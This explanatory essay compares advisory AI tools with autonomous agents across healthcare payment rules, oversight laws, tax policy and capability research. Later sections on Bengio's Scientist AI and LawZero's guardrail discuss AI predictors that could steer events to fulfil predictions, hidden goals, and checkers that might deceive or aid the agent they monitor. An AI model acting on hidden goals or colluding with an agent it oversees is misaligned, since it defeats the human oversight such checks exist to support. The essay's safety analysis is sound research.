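Payment has already helped one advisory tool dominate its market. Computer-aided detection, or CAD, marks suspicious areas on a mammogram for a radiologist to recheck. The FDA approved it in 1998, and Medicare, the public insurer for older Americans, began paying more for it in 2002. By 2008, radiologists were using CAD on about three quarters of Medicare's screening mammograms.

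Two large studies found that computer-aided detection (CAD) didn't make radiologists more accurate. *Influence of Computer-Aided Detection on Performance of Screening Mammography* (Fenton, Taplin and colleagues, 2007) examined 429,345 mammograms from 43 American facilities, seven of which began using CAD during the study. *Diagnostic Accuracy of Digital Screening Mammography With and Without Computer-Aided Detection* (Lehman, Wellman and colleagues, 2015) compared 495,818 digital mammograms read with CAD to 129,807 read without it.

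| | Fenton: before CAD | Fenton: after CAD | Lehman: without CAD | Lehman: with CAD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of cancers detected | 80.4% | 84.0% | 87.3% | 85.3% |
| Share of healthy women correctly cleared | 90.2% | 87.2% | 91.4% | 91.6% |
| Cancers found per 1,000 mammograms | 4.15 | 4.20 | 4.1 | 4.1 |

In Fenton's study, the apparent improvement in detecting cancer could easily be due to chance, but the increase in false alarms was statistically significant. For every 1,000 healthy women, radiologists recalled about 128 for more tests after their facility adopted CAD, compared with 98 before. The biopsy rate rose by almost 20%. Lehman found no such increase, perhaps because radiologists had learned to ignore false marks or because the software had improved. Neither study assigned CAD at random, but samples of this size should have revealed any benefit large enough to justify the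 expense, which Lehman and colleagues put at more than $400 million a year in the United States.

Medicare paid for the use of computer-aided detection (CAD) whatever the radiologist did with its marks and whether or not patients benefited, so a clinic could profit from advice that changed nothing. Fear of lawsuits over missed tumors may also have led clinics to adopt CAD. But European screening programs, which usually have two radiologists read each mammogram, used it much less. From 2017, new American billing codes included CAD in the price of the mammogram, which ended the separate payment.

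Better software has since produced better results. In Sweden's MASAI trial, which involved more than 100,000 women, AI-supported screening found 29% more cancers with 44% fewer readings by radiologists. The AI marked suspicious areas and also assigned each scan to one or two radiologists. Much of the labor saving came from those assignments, which the AI made on its own. A payment rule that covered only the AI's advice would exclude part of what makes the software worth buying.

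### Subsidies and mandates for decision support

The subsidies that helped put electronic records into most American hospitals also required decision support. Under a 2009 law, a doctor could receive up to $44,000 from Medicare for making "meaningful use" of electronic records. In the program's first stage, which began in 2011, doctors had to turn on warnings about drug interactions and allergies and add one decision support rule of their choice. The second stage required five decision support features, most of them linked to measures of care quality.

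These conditions guaranteed sales of advisory software whether or not it helped. A hospital qualified by switching the features on, even if its doctors dismissed nearly every warning. The subsidy also gave vendors little reason to remove bad alerts, because an alert that everyone ignored counted as much as a useful one.

Congress later tried to make doctors consult the advice. A 2014 law required Medicare to stop paying for certain outpatient CT, MRI and other advanced scans unless the ordering doctor had first used software to check whether the scan was appropriate. This should have guaranteed demand for an advisory tool, but Medicare repeatedly postponed the penalties, partly because it couldn't reliably match each consultation to a payment claim. It withdrew the program's regulations from January 2024 without ever having refused a claim on these grounds.

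Even if the mandate had worked, it would only have required doctors to consult the software, not follow it. A vendor could have met the demand with a form that took ten seconds to complete. Paying clinics to order fewer unnecessary scans would have given them a better reason to look for advice that worked, but Medicare would then have had to judge which scans were unnecessary.

### Eye screening with a billing code

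Autonomous eye screening shows that approval and payment don't guarantee demand for an agent either. A clinic photographs the patient's eyes, and the software decides on the spot whether the patient needs a specialist. No doctor reviews the image first, but the specialist still makes the final diagnosis and decides on treatment.

Supporters of the autonomous AI eye exam for people with diabetes secured nearly every kind of official backing. *A reimbursement framework for artificial intelligence in healthcare* reports that the American Diabetes Association supported autonomous screening in its 2020 standards of care. An organization that rates American health plans also began counting the AI exam toward its measure of how many patients with diabetes get their eyes checked, which gave health plans a reason to want the exams done. In January 2021 the exam got its own billing code, 92229.

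A code lets a clinic describe a service, but an insurer still has to decide what to pay. The American Academy of Ophthalmology's *Medicare Carrier Underprices New AI Screening Code* reports that three of the regional contractors that handle Medicare's claims set the price of AI screening at $54.51, as the Academy had recommended, while the contractor for Kentucky and Ohio declined to. In 2019, Medicare paid about $16 or $37, depending on the code, when a person assessed the images remotely, according to Retinal Physician's *Reimbursement for Teleophthalmology for Remote Diabetic Eye Screening*.

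Few clinics used the new code. Shah and colleagues searched the records of nearly 5 million patients with diabetes at 62 American health care organizations and found that only 0.09% had received the AI exam (Hutton, 2024, *Study examines the use of AI–based detection of diabetic retinopathy*). Use of the exam barely changed, from 58 times per 100,000 patients in 2021 to 58.6 in 2023, while use of the older codes for remote imaging, in which people read the photographs, rose by 185%.

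These organizations don't represent the whole country, and the figures wouldn't include clinics that screen patients without billing. The maker of IDx-DR has reported a much wider spread, to more than 1,000 clinics, but a clinic can own the system and seldom use it. Since human-read screening grew, clinics seem to have wanted remote eye exams but been unwilling to change how they got them.

Setup costs are a likely reason. Suppose a camera costs $15,000, and each exam costs the clinic $30 for the software and $10 for staff time. At a price of $54.51, the clinic would earn $14.51 per exam and need about 1,030 exams to pay for the camera. One group of clinics described by KFF Health News did about 700 AI exams in a year, so it would need about a year and a half under these assumptions. If the insurer paid only $40, the clinic would never recover the cost. KFF Health News also attributes slow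 adoption of AI devices to technical obstacles, concerns about fairness and difficulty fitting them into existing systems. Most of these problems affect advisory tools too.

The exams may still be worth having. Nearly a quarter of the clinics' exams detected retinopathy. The Ophthalmologist's *AI Boosts Diabetic Eye Care Access* describes a Johns Hopkins study of 3,745 adults, which suggests that screening during a primary care visit may help more patients reach a specialist. But many of those benefits go to patients and health plans, while the clinic buys the camera, a problem hospitals also had with Sedasys.

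At least one assistive product spread faster. Software that looks for signs of a weak heart in an electrocardiogram got a temporary billing code in January 2023. By the end of that year, almost 40,000 Medicare patients had received the service, making it the second most used AI service in Manatt's *AI-Enabled Care Is on the Rise for Medicare Beneficiaries*. The numbers come from a different population, and Manatt thinks a Mayo Clinic trial probably explains them, so they aren't evidence that buyers preferred advice. They do suggest that a large institution willing to organize the work can matter more than a billing code. *Human-centered AI in healthcare teams* notes that temporary codes of this kind don't guarantee payment.

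### What human-oversight rules require

The European Union's AI Act requires human oversight of AI systems it classifies as high-risk, including those used in hiring, credit scoring and many medical devices. Developers must design these systems so that the people overseeing them can understand their limits, watch for automation bias, disregard their output and stop them. The organization using the system must assign oversight to people with suitable training and authority. In 2026, EU lawmakers agreed to postpone these duties from August 2026 to December 2, 2027 for uses such as hiring, and from August 2027 to August 2, 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices.

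The Act doesn't generally require a person to approve each action. A hospital could let the insulin program set the pump if a trained nurse watched several pumps and could stop any of them. Oversight would raise the cost of monitoring the autonomous version, but in the hospital example that cost would have to rise from 1 to 2.65 per case before advice at 90% uptake became the better purchase. So the rule seems more likely to create demand for bounded autonomy than for advisory tools. The rule is strictest for systems that identify people remotely from their faces or other physical features. For most uses of these systems, two qualified people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it.

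Another part of the Act may encourage weak advice. A system on the list of sensitive uses is not classed as high-risk if it only does a task such as preparing a file for a person to assess, and doesn't materially influence the decision. This exception doesn't apply if the system profiles people. A vendor of software for sorting job applications could therefore save a lot of money by making its advice less influential. The FDA's exemption, by contrast, covers advice that may well change a decision, as long as the doctor can see the reasons for it.

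American federal agencies follow two memoranda that the White House budget office issued in April 2025. One of them, *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust*, covers "high-impact" AI, meaning AI whose output is a principal basis for decisions with serious effects on people's rights or safety. Agencies must test these systems before using them, monitor them, train the staff who operate them and provide suitable human oversight. Advice can be the principal basis for a decision that an official signs, so requiring a signature doesn't necessarily exempt a product from these rules. This removes one reason to buy a product that is advisory in name only, but it doesn't favor products that give useful advice.

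The companion memorandum, *Driving Efficient Acquisition of Artificial Intelligence in Government*, covers how agencies buy AI, and is mainly about competition, control of government data and avoiding dependence on one vendor. A third memorandum, from December 2025, requires that the language models agencies buy be truthful and politically neutral. An agent can meet all these conditions as easily as an advisory tool can. If the government wanted to support advisory tools, it could require bidders to offer an advisory mode and then compare it with the autonomous mode on the same work, including the hours staff spend on approval.

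Cybersecurity agencies from the United States, Britain, Australia, Canada and New Zealand published joint guidance on adopting AI agents in May 2026. They advise organizations to begin with low-risk tasks, give agents no more access than they need and keep human approval for actions that could do serious harm. The guidance isn't binding, but a cautious buyer may copy it into a contract. Like the European rule, it is meant to limit agents, on the assumption that organizations will use them. A vendor of advisory tools could benefit while a customer is starting cautiously, then lose that customer as it comes to trust agents with more freedom.

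### Laws that reserve refusals for doctors

Some American states have passed laws that require a human to make certain decisions. Since January 2025, California's Physicians Make Decisions Act has barred health insurers from letting AI refuse, delay or change care on grounds of medical necessity. Only a doctor or another qualified health professional can make that decision. An insurer can still use AI to collect the records and recommend a decision, so the law protects a market for advisory tools.

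It protects that market only for refusals. Insurers can let software approve requests by itself, which saves doctors' time and is unlikely to anger patients. The natural product is therefore an agent that approves the easy cases and sends the rest to a doctor. This division makes sense for patients, who can be left without treatment by a wrongful refusal, whereas a wrongful approval mostly costs the insurer money.

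Even when a doctor signs off on a decision, the review may be minimal. ProPublica reported in 2023 that doctors at the insurer Cigna had refused more than 300,000 claims over two months in 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. Software had selected the claims, and the doctors signed the refusals in batches. Cigna disputed the report and said the process sped up payment for routine care. If the report is right, a law that required only a doctor's signature would not have changed how Cigna handled these claims.

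Arizona's law, in force since July 2026, goes further by requiring a medical director to review each refusal individually, use independent judgment and not rely solely on anyone else's recommendation. This comes closer to creating demand for useful advice, because a doctor who has to form an opinion benefits from software that finds the relevant page of a long medical record. But an inspector would have trouble proving that a doctor hadn't used independent judgment. Records of how long each review took and how often doctors disagreed with the software would make the rule easier to enforce.

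Insurers also have a financial reason to keep the review short. In January 2026 Medicare began a trial in six states in which technology companies use AI to help decide whether certain treatments are necessary. A licensed clinician has to confirm each refusal, but the companies receive a share of the money that refusals save. They would earn less if their clinicians often disagreed with the software.

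### Utah's trial of autonomous renewals

Utah has moved in the opposite direction. In January 2026, Politico reported that the state was letting the start-up Doctronic renew prescriptions without a doctor's approval. Many people take the same drug for years and need a prescriber to renew it, which often means a quick look at the record and a signature. For $4, Doctronic's AI asks patients about their health and, if it finds no problem, sends the renewal to a pharmacy.

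The trial covers about 190 common drugs and excludes riskier ones, such as addictive painkillers. Doctors check the first 250 renewals in each class of drugs before the AI acts alone, and it passes uncertain cases to a doctor. Doctronic bought malpractice insurance for the AI. The trial is possible because a Utah office can temporarily waive state rules for companies that test AI under agreed conditions.

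The state is testing whether a doctor's signature on a routine renewal is worth its cost. If a doctor earning $150 an hour spends two minutes on each renewal, the signature costs $5 in labor alone. That is worth paying only if doctors catch enough patients who should stop or change the drug. The first 250 cases in each class could help show whether they do, provided the company or the state publishes how often doctors disagreed with the AI and who was right. These cases can't rule out rare serious errors, because finding none in 250 would still be consistent with a true rate of about 1 in 80.

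Low prices and convenience will probably attract patients to Doctronic, but that demand wouldn't show that they had rejected advisory tools. However good its advice, an advisory tool sold to patients can't complete a task that legally requires a professional's permission, such as renewing most prescriptions.

### Taxes that make approval expensive

Tax rules affect the same choice without mentioning AI. In *Does the US Tax Code Favor Automation?* (2020), Acemoglu, Manera and Restrepo estimated an effective tax rate of 25.5% to 33.5% on American labor. The rate on equipment and software was about 10% in the 2010s and about 5% after the 2017 tax reform. A company can therefore find it profitable to replace a worker with a machine that is no more productive. They calculate that better-balanced taxes would raise employment by about 4%. If the government couldn't change these taxes that much,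 they would consider a tax on automating tasks that people still do nearly as well as machines.

This argument applies to advisory tools because they need more human labor than agents do. The effect is probably modest. In the hospital example, suppose the cost of all the nurses' time includes a 25.5% tax, whether they are approving advice, dismissing it or monitoring the autonomous version. Abolishing the tax would reduce the cost of using a recommendation from 3 to about 2.4. At 90% uptake, the autonomous version's lead would shrink only from 1.65 to about 1.3, because monitoring would get cheaper too.

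The effect would be larger for a buyer who expects an agent to free up a lot of other labor, since lower taxes would also make that labor less expensive to keep. Many American hospitals are nonprofits that pay no tax on their profits, so the tax advantages of buying equipment matter less to them than to an ordinary company, but they still pay payroll taxes on their nurses. A tax reform would reach far more buyers than a rule about medical software, but it would make all human work cheaper, including work done without a computer's advice.

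## Whether non-agentic AI can match agents in capability

Cheaper labor and more favorable rules would do little for an advisory tool whose answers are worse than an agent's. In *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, Gwern argues that agents will save time and money, and that acting makes a system better at learning and reasoning. If so, AI trained only to predict will give worse advice than an agent, even to a buyer willing to pay people to approve its recommendations.

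### How acting could improve answers

Gwern counts many of the choices a neural network can make as actions, including which parts of an input to focus on, how long to work on a hard question, whether to consult a database, which examples to learn from and which experiments to run.

Suppose a drug starts working at some dose between 0 and 1,000 milligrams, and a researcher wants to find that dose to within 1 milligram. A program that chooses each test can try 500 first, then 250 or 750 depending on the result, and so on. Each test halves the range, so the program needs 10 tests. A program that learns from randomly chosen doses would need roughly 1,000. Gwern cites this kind of result from research on active learning, where the number of examples needed for an error of ε can fall from about 1/ε to about log(1/ε). The drug example is a toy problem without noise. For experiments that compare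 several treatments, Gwern says gains of 50% or more are possible.

Records of what people did also have gaps. Experts avoid the worst mistakes, so a model trained only on their records gets few examples of what happens after one. AlphaGo, Google DeepMind's program for the board game Go, first reached professional level by learning to predict the moves in human games. It then became superhuman by playing against itself and reaching positions that had never appeared in those games.

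Go is unusually well suited to learning by trial and error, because a simulated game takes very little computing and has a clear winner. A hospital can't try a million insulin doses on its patients to learn which ones work. Even when a model is trained by trial and error, a vendor can sell it as an advisory tool, just as AlphaGo could have displayed its best move and left a person to play it. The benefits of trial and error are therefore a much stronger argument against non-agentic AI than against advisory tools.

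Non-agentic AI can use some of the actions on Gwern's list. For example, a system can concentrate on part of an image without having any preference about what happens in the world. But it is harder for a system to learn from the consequences of its own actions without becoming an agent.

### Whether an agent can always fall back on advice

Gwern also gives a short proof that the best agent must be at least as good as the best tool, since an agent can always limit itself to giving advice. The proof assumes that the agent has enough data to learn when acting doesn't help, and that it will be used long enough for the gains from exploring to make up for the losses.

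A buyer has to choose among the systems on sale, which may not meet those conditions. Suppose acting gains 5 in a tenth of cases and loses 1 in the rest. An agent that acts only when it should gains an average of 0.5 per case over an advisory tool. If it also acts in 60% of the cases where it should hold back, it loses an average of 0.54 per case from those mistakes and ends up 0.04 behind the tool.

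Gwern acknowledges that agents are harder to build, can take much more computation to train, and may need more data for some parts. Gwern still expects agents to win eventually, by a margin that probably grows with better computers and larger datasets. That may be right about capability, but a buyer also has to pay to test whether a system that can act will refrain from acting when it should.

### Barak's case for prediction

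The computer scientist Boaz Barak agrees that agents are useful and that companies will build them, but he expects tools and agents to specialize instead of competing. He expects most of the intelligence to come from very large models trained to predict existing data, because a model can't take trillions of training steps if it has to act and wait for a reward each time. Barak described GPT-3.5, an early ChatGPT model, as an "intelligence forklift" with a light adapter that made it a useful chatbot, and said that building the forklift took 99.9% of the computation.

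If Barak is right, a company that builds only predictive models can get most of an agent's intelligence. But the predictive model may account for less of an agent's commercial value than of its computation, because customers may be paying mainly for what the adapter lets the model do. Barak doesn't claim that tools alone would bring the same economic benefits.

His figure also describes older models. In July 2025 the AI company xAI said it had trained Grok 4 with reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for successful attempts, at about the scale of its initial training on data. Learning to predict data may still supply most of such a model's knowledge, but reinforcement learning is no longer a small part of its training.

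### Agents and single answers compared

Agents have a large advantage when they need to find information. Wei, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *BrowseComp*, tested OpenAI's models on questions whose answers are hard to find online but easy to check:

| System | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| GPT-4o, answering directly | 0.6% |
| GPT-4o with web browsing | 1.9% |
| o1, which reasons before answering but had no web access | 9.9% |
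| Deep Research, an agent trained to search the web | 51.5% |

Giving GPT-4o a browser barely helped, which suggests that tools do little for a model that hasn't learned to use them. Deep Research was trained on similar tasks, and the questions were designed to require searching, so the gap between it and GPT-4o would probably be smaller in ordinary work.

A fixed procedure can sometimes beat an agent. In *Agentless*, Xia, Deng and colleagues (2024) had a language model locate a software bug, write possible fixes and test them, without letting it decide what to do next. This procedure fixed 32% of a standard set of bugs, more than any open-source agent at the time, at about $0.70 each. Newer models trained for agentic programming have since far surpassed that score.

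Agents usually need more computation than non-agentic AI. Anthropic's *How we built our multi-agent research system* (2025) reports that the company's agents used about 4 times as many tokens as a chat, and teams of agents about 15 times as many. If a single answer costs 2 cents, a team of agents would cost 30 cents. The extra 28 cents would add up to $280,000 a day for a company that scores a million transactions daily. In the hospital example, it would only reduce autonomy's lead at 90% uptake from $1.65 to $1.37 per case.

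Long tasks also give an agent more chances to fail. If each of 50 steps has a 99% chance of success and the agent can't correct mistakes, it will finish the task only about 61% of the time. On *τ-bench*, a simulated customer service test (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024), GPT-4o completed fewer than half of the tasks, and fewer than a quarter of the retail tasks eight times in a row. Current models are much better, but a buyer should still ask for repeated trials, since an average success rate can hide this inconsistency.

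In these comparisons, agents do better than single answers when the question leaves out necessary facts, and worse when it includes them. The comparisons don't test non-agentic AI, because developers had also trained the single-answer models to be helpful assistants.

### How Scientist AI would work

Scientist AI, which Bengio and colleagues proposed in 2025, would be non-agentic by design. One part, the world model, proposes theories that could explain the data. The other, the inference machine, answers questions by weighing those theories:

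probability of an answer = sum over theories of (probability of the theory × probability of the answer if the theory is true)

Suppose a factory pump is vibrating. The system estimates a 70% probability that a bearing is worn and a 30% probability that the mounting is loose. The pump has a 60% chance of failing this week if the bearing is worn, and 10% if the mounting is loose. The overall chance of failure this week is then 0.7 × 0.6 + 0.3 × 0.1, or 45%. The system has no preference about whether the pump fails, and a person decides whether to replace it.

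*Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) describes a newer version of the design. The first step is to rewrite the training data to separate facts from claims. For example, "The pump is safe" might become "the manufacturer wrote that the pump is safe," which leaves the system to estimate whether the claim is true. This is meant to let the model explain what people write without learning to imitate their goals.

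Developers then train a Predictor to estimate the probability that a given statement is true. For harder questions, an Explainer generates intermediate statements, like the steps of a proof, and the Predictor evaluates them.

An AI might change the world to make its predictions come true. LawZero's *The Case for Scientist AI* compares this danger to a footballer who predicts that Brazil will lose, then throws the game to be right. A Predictor that learns only from a fixed set of past data gains nothing by influencing events, because training never rewards it for what happens after it gives an answer.

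Separate software controls whether each answer is released. It queries the Predictor for the probability of harm if the answer is released and if it is withheld, and withholds the answer if releasing it would raise the log-odds of harm by more than a set limit. In LawZero's example, a user asks whether a procedure would produce a deadly toxin. Releasing the answer has a 30% chance of causing harm, so the software withholds it. If the chance of harm were 1% with the answer withheld, releasing it would multiply the odds of harm by about 42.

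Bengio, Richardson and colleagues also prove a limit on the risk that training produces a dangerous Predictor:

probability of a dangerous Predictor ≤ C × R

R is the largest share of dangerous Predictors among those with a similar training error, before training favors any of them. C is the largest factor by which training could multiply that share. If R were one in a billion and C were 1,000, the risk would be at most one in a million. The paper argues that both numbers should be small, but it doesn't measure them. The result covers hidden goals in the Predictor, not misuse or honest mistakes.

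The design partly answers Gwern's argument. Bengio and colleagues argue that a system can use its probabilities to design informative experiments without being an agent. People or separate software could then run the experiments. But the results can't change the Predictor during the same training run. They can only be added to the dataset for a later run, although a user could presumably mention them in a question. That delay matters little when an experiment takes six months, but it could be a serious handicap in programming, where an agent can learn from thousands of attempts a day.

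No one knows whether the Predictor would be accurate enough to compete with agents. The 2026 paper sets requirements for rewriting the data but doesn't provide a finished algorithm, and its formal accuracy results assume ever more data and computation. It also assumes, subject to testing, that the Predictor can judge facts in fields where most of the data consists of people's claims.

### What LawZero has to show so far

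Bengio launched LawZero, a nonprofit, in June 2025 to develop Scientist AI. It had raised more than US$35 million by August, according to The Logic's *Gates Foundation backs Bengio’s LawZero for AI safety research*. In September 2026, LawZero announced that Canada and Germany had committed up to C$300 million (LawZero, 2026). BetaKit's *Yoshua Bengio’s LawZero receives $300 million backing from Canada and Germany* reports that the money will help pay for an office in Berlin and computing infrastructure in Canada. NVIDIA had also donated computing resources in July.

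The money is enough for serious research, though it is much less than the leading AI companies spend. It also comes from governments, charities and a chipmaker, so it isn't evidence that customers want the product.

LawZero has published little experimental evidence. In November 2026, its research page featured one experimental paper, which tested whether existing language models could detect changes that researchers made to their internal activity. The models could, often with perfect accuracy. This result may help researchers learn whether a model can tell when it is being trained, but it doesn't show how well a Scientist AI would perform.

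Be Giant's *How to keep AI in check?* (2026) reports that LawZero plans to demonstrate its first working products in 2027. LawZero doesn't seem to have published any comparison of its Scientist AI with an agent, so the claim that non-agentic AI can match agents rests on theory for now.

### Selling answers

Non-agentic AI is most likely to match agents where buyers only need a prediction. An insurer wants to know how likely a house is to flood, and a drug company wants to know which of 10,000 molecules to test. Both already have a way to act on the answer, and both need probabilities they can trust. An insurer that prices a 3% risk as 2% will lose money on average.

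Buyers will compare a non-agentic model's accuracy and price with those of an agent that researches the question before answering. They probably won't pay extra just because the model has no goals. A single prediction from the model should cost less than the agent's research, which matters when a buyer needs predictions for 10,000 molecules. For one big decision, the agent may be worth the extra cost.

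Non-agentic AI could have difficulty competing with agents in scientific research. LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026) expects Scientist AI to speed up research by suggesting hypotheses. Agents can also suggest hypotheses, and some can test them. ARIA, a British government research funder, describes systems that design experiments, run them in automated laboratories and use the results to plan more in *Can an AI Scientist really discover knowledge?* (2026). ARIA considers this work to be at an early stage. If it succeeds, a laboratory may prefer to buy a system that carries out the whole process over one that only suggests hypotheses.

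### Selling a checker for agents

LawZero's first product is supposed to be a guardrail that estimates whether another AI system's action would cause harm and blocks the action if the risk is too high. Demand for the guardrail would grow with the use of agents.

Its value depends heavily on false alarms. Suppose an agent takes 100,000 actions, and the checker stops 80% of the harmful ones and 1% of the harmless ones. Each harmful action costs $500, and each unnecessary stop costs $5:

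| | 1 action in 100 is harmful | 1 in 10,000 is harmful |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful actions stopped | 800 | 8 |
| Harmless actions stopped | 990 | 1,000 |
| Loss prevented | $400,000 | $4,000 |
| Cost of unnecessary stops | $4,950 | $5,000 |

A checker that is well worth buying for an agent that often causes harm is a waste of money for one that rarely does, unless the rare harms are very expensive. As agents improve, a checker will have to raise fewer false alarms to remain worth buying.

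LawZero's product will also have to compete with ordinary language models that check agents' work. LawZero argues that a checker without goals has no reason to deceive anyone or help the agent it is checking. That could be valuable, but a buyer can't see the difference in a demonstration. Insurers or regulators might create demand by asking for evidence that a checker is independent of the agent.

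A successful non-agentic checker would make agents safer by blocking unsafe actions without a person approving each decision. That would give companies another reason to buy agents rather than advisory tools. Non-agentic AI could therefore succeed commercially while advisory tools lose customers.

### Turning an advisory model into an agent

Customers can write a short program that carries out an advisory model's answer and then prompts the model for the next one, creating the kind of loop that Bengio and colleagues warn about. In 2023, an open-source program called AutoGPT did this with GPT-4.

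A model that returns only probabilities takes more work to use, because the program has to generate possible actions and query the model about each one. With 20 options at each of 50 steps, that makes 1,000 queries. At a tenth of a cent each, they would cost $1, still much less than an hour of someone's time.

A non-agentic model can become part of an agent without being changed. One reader of the 2025 paper by Bengio and colleagues objected on the online forum LessWrong that a program that rates chess moves becomes an agent once its outputs are labeled as moves. This weakens the distinction between agentic and non-agentic products, but the models still differ. With a non-agentic model, the goal is in the customer's program, where an inspector can read it. A model that has acquired its own goals could pursue them even when the program specifies a different one.

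LawZero's design puts any agency the system needs into separate code that people can audit, and uses the Predictor to check for harm. Bengio, Richardson and colleagues say their proof doesn't cover the safety of agents built this way.

Customers have obvious reasons to build these loops. The forum essay *Tools want to become agents* argues that, for almost any goal, the best plan a capable tool could recommend is to let the tool pursue the goal itself. Google's operators likewise concluded that their cooling system should carry out its own advice after they grew tired of doing so themselves. One commenter on the essay asked how to stop people from gradually making a tool more agentic when "each little bit seems like a good idea at the time."

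Vendors could forbid automated use in their contracts, limit how fast customers can ask questions, or stop the AI from recommending actions, but each restriction would also inconvenience customers who only want advice. A guardrail against dangerous requests would not stop most automated loops, because they would do harmless things like reordering stock. A customer with a copy of the model could also remove the guardrail.

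Customers can build an agent by running an advisory tool in a loop that acts on its advice, which limits how far prices or rules can separate the markets for advice and agents. Suppose a vendor charges $1 a case for advice and $3 for an agent that acts on it. If a customer can build and run the loop for 50 cents a case, the vendor can't charge much more than $1.50 for the agent. If a $2 tax on each case an agent handles applied only to agents that vendors sell, customers would avoid it by buying the advice and automating it themselves. To affect those customers, a tax, insurance requirement or liability rule would have to apply to whoever runs the loop.
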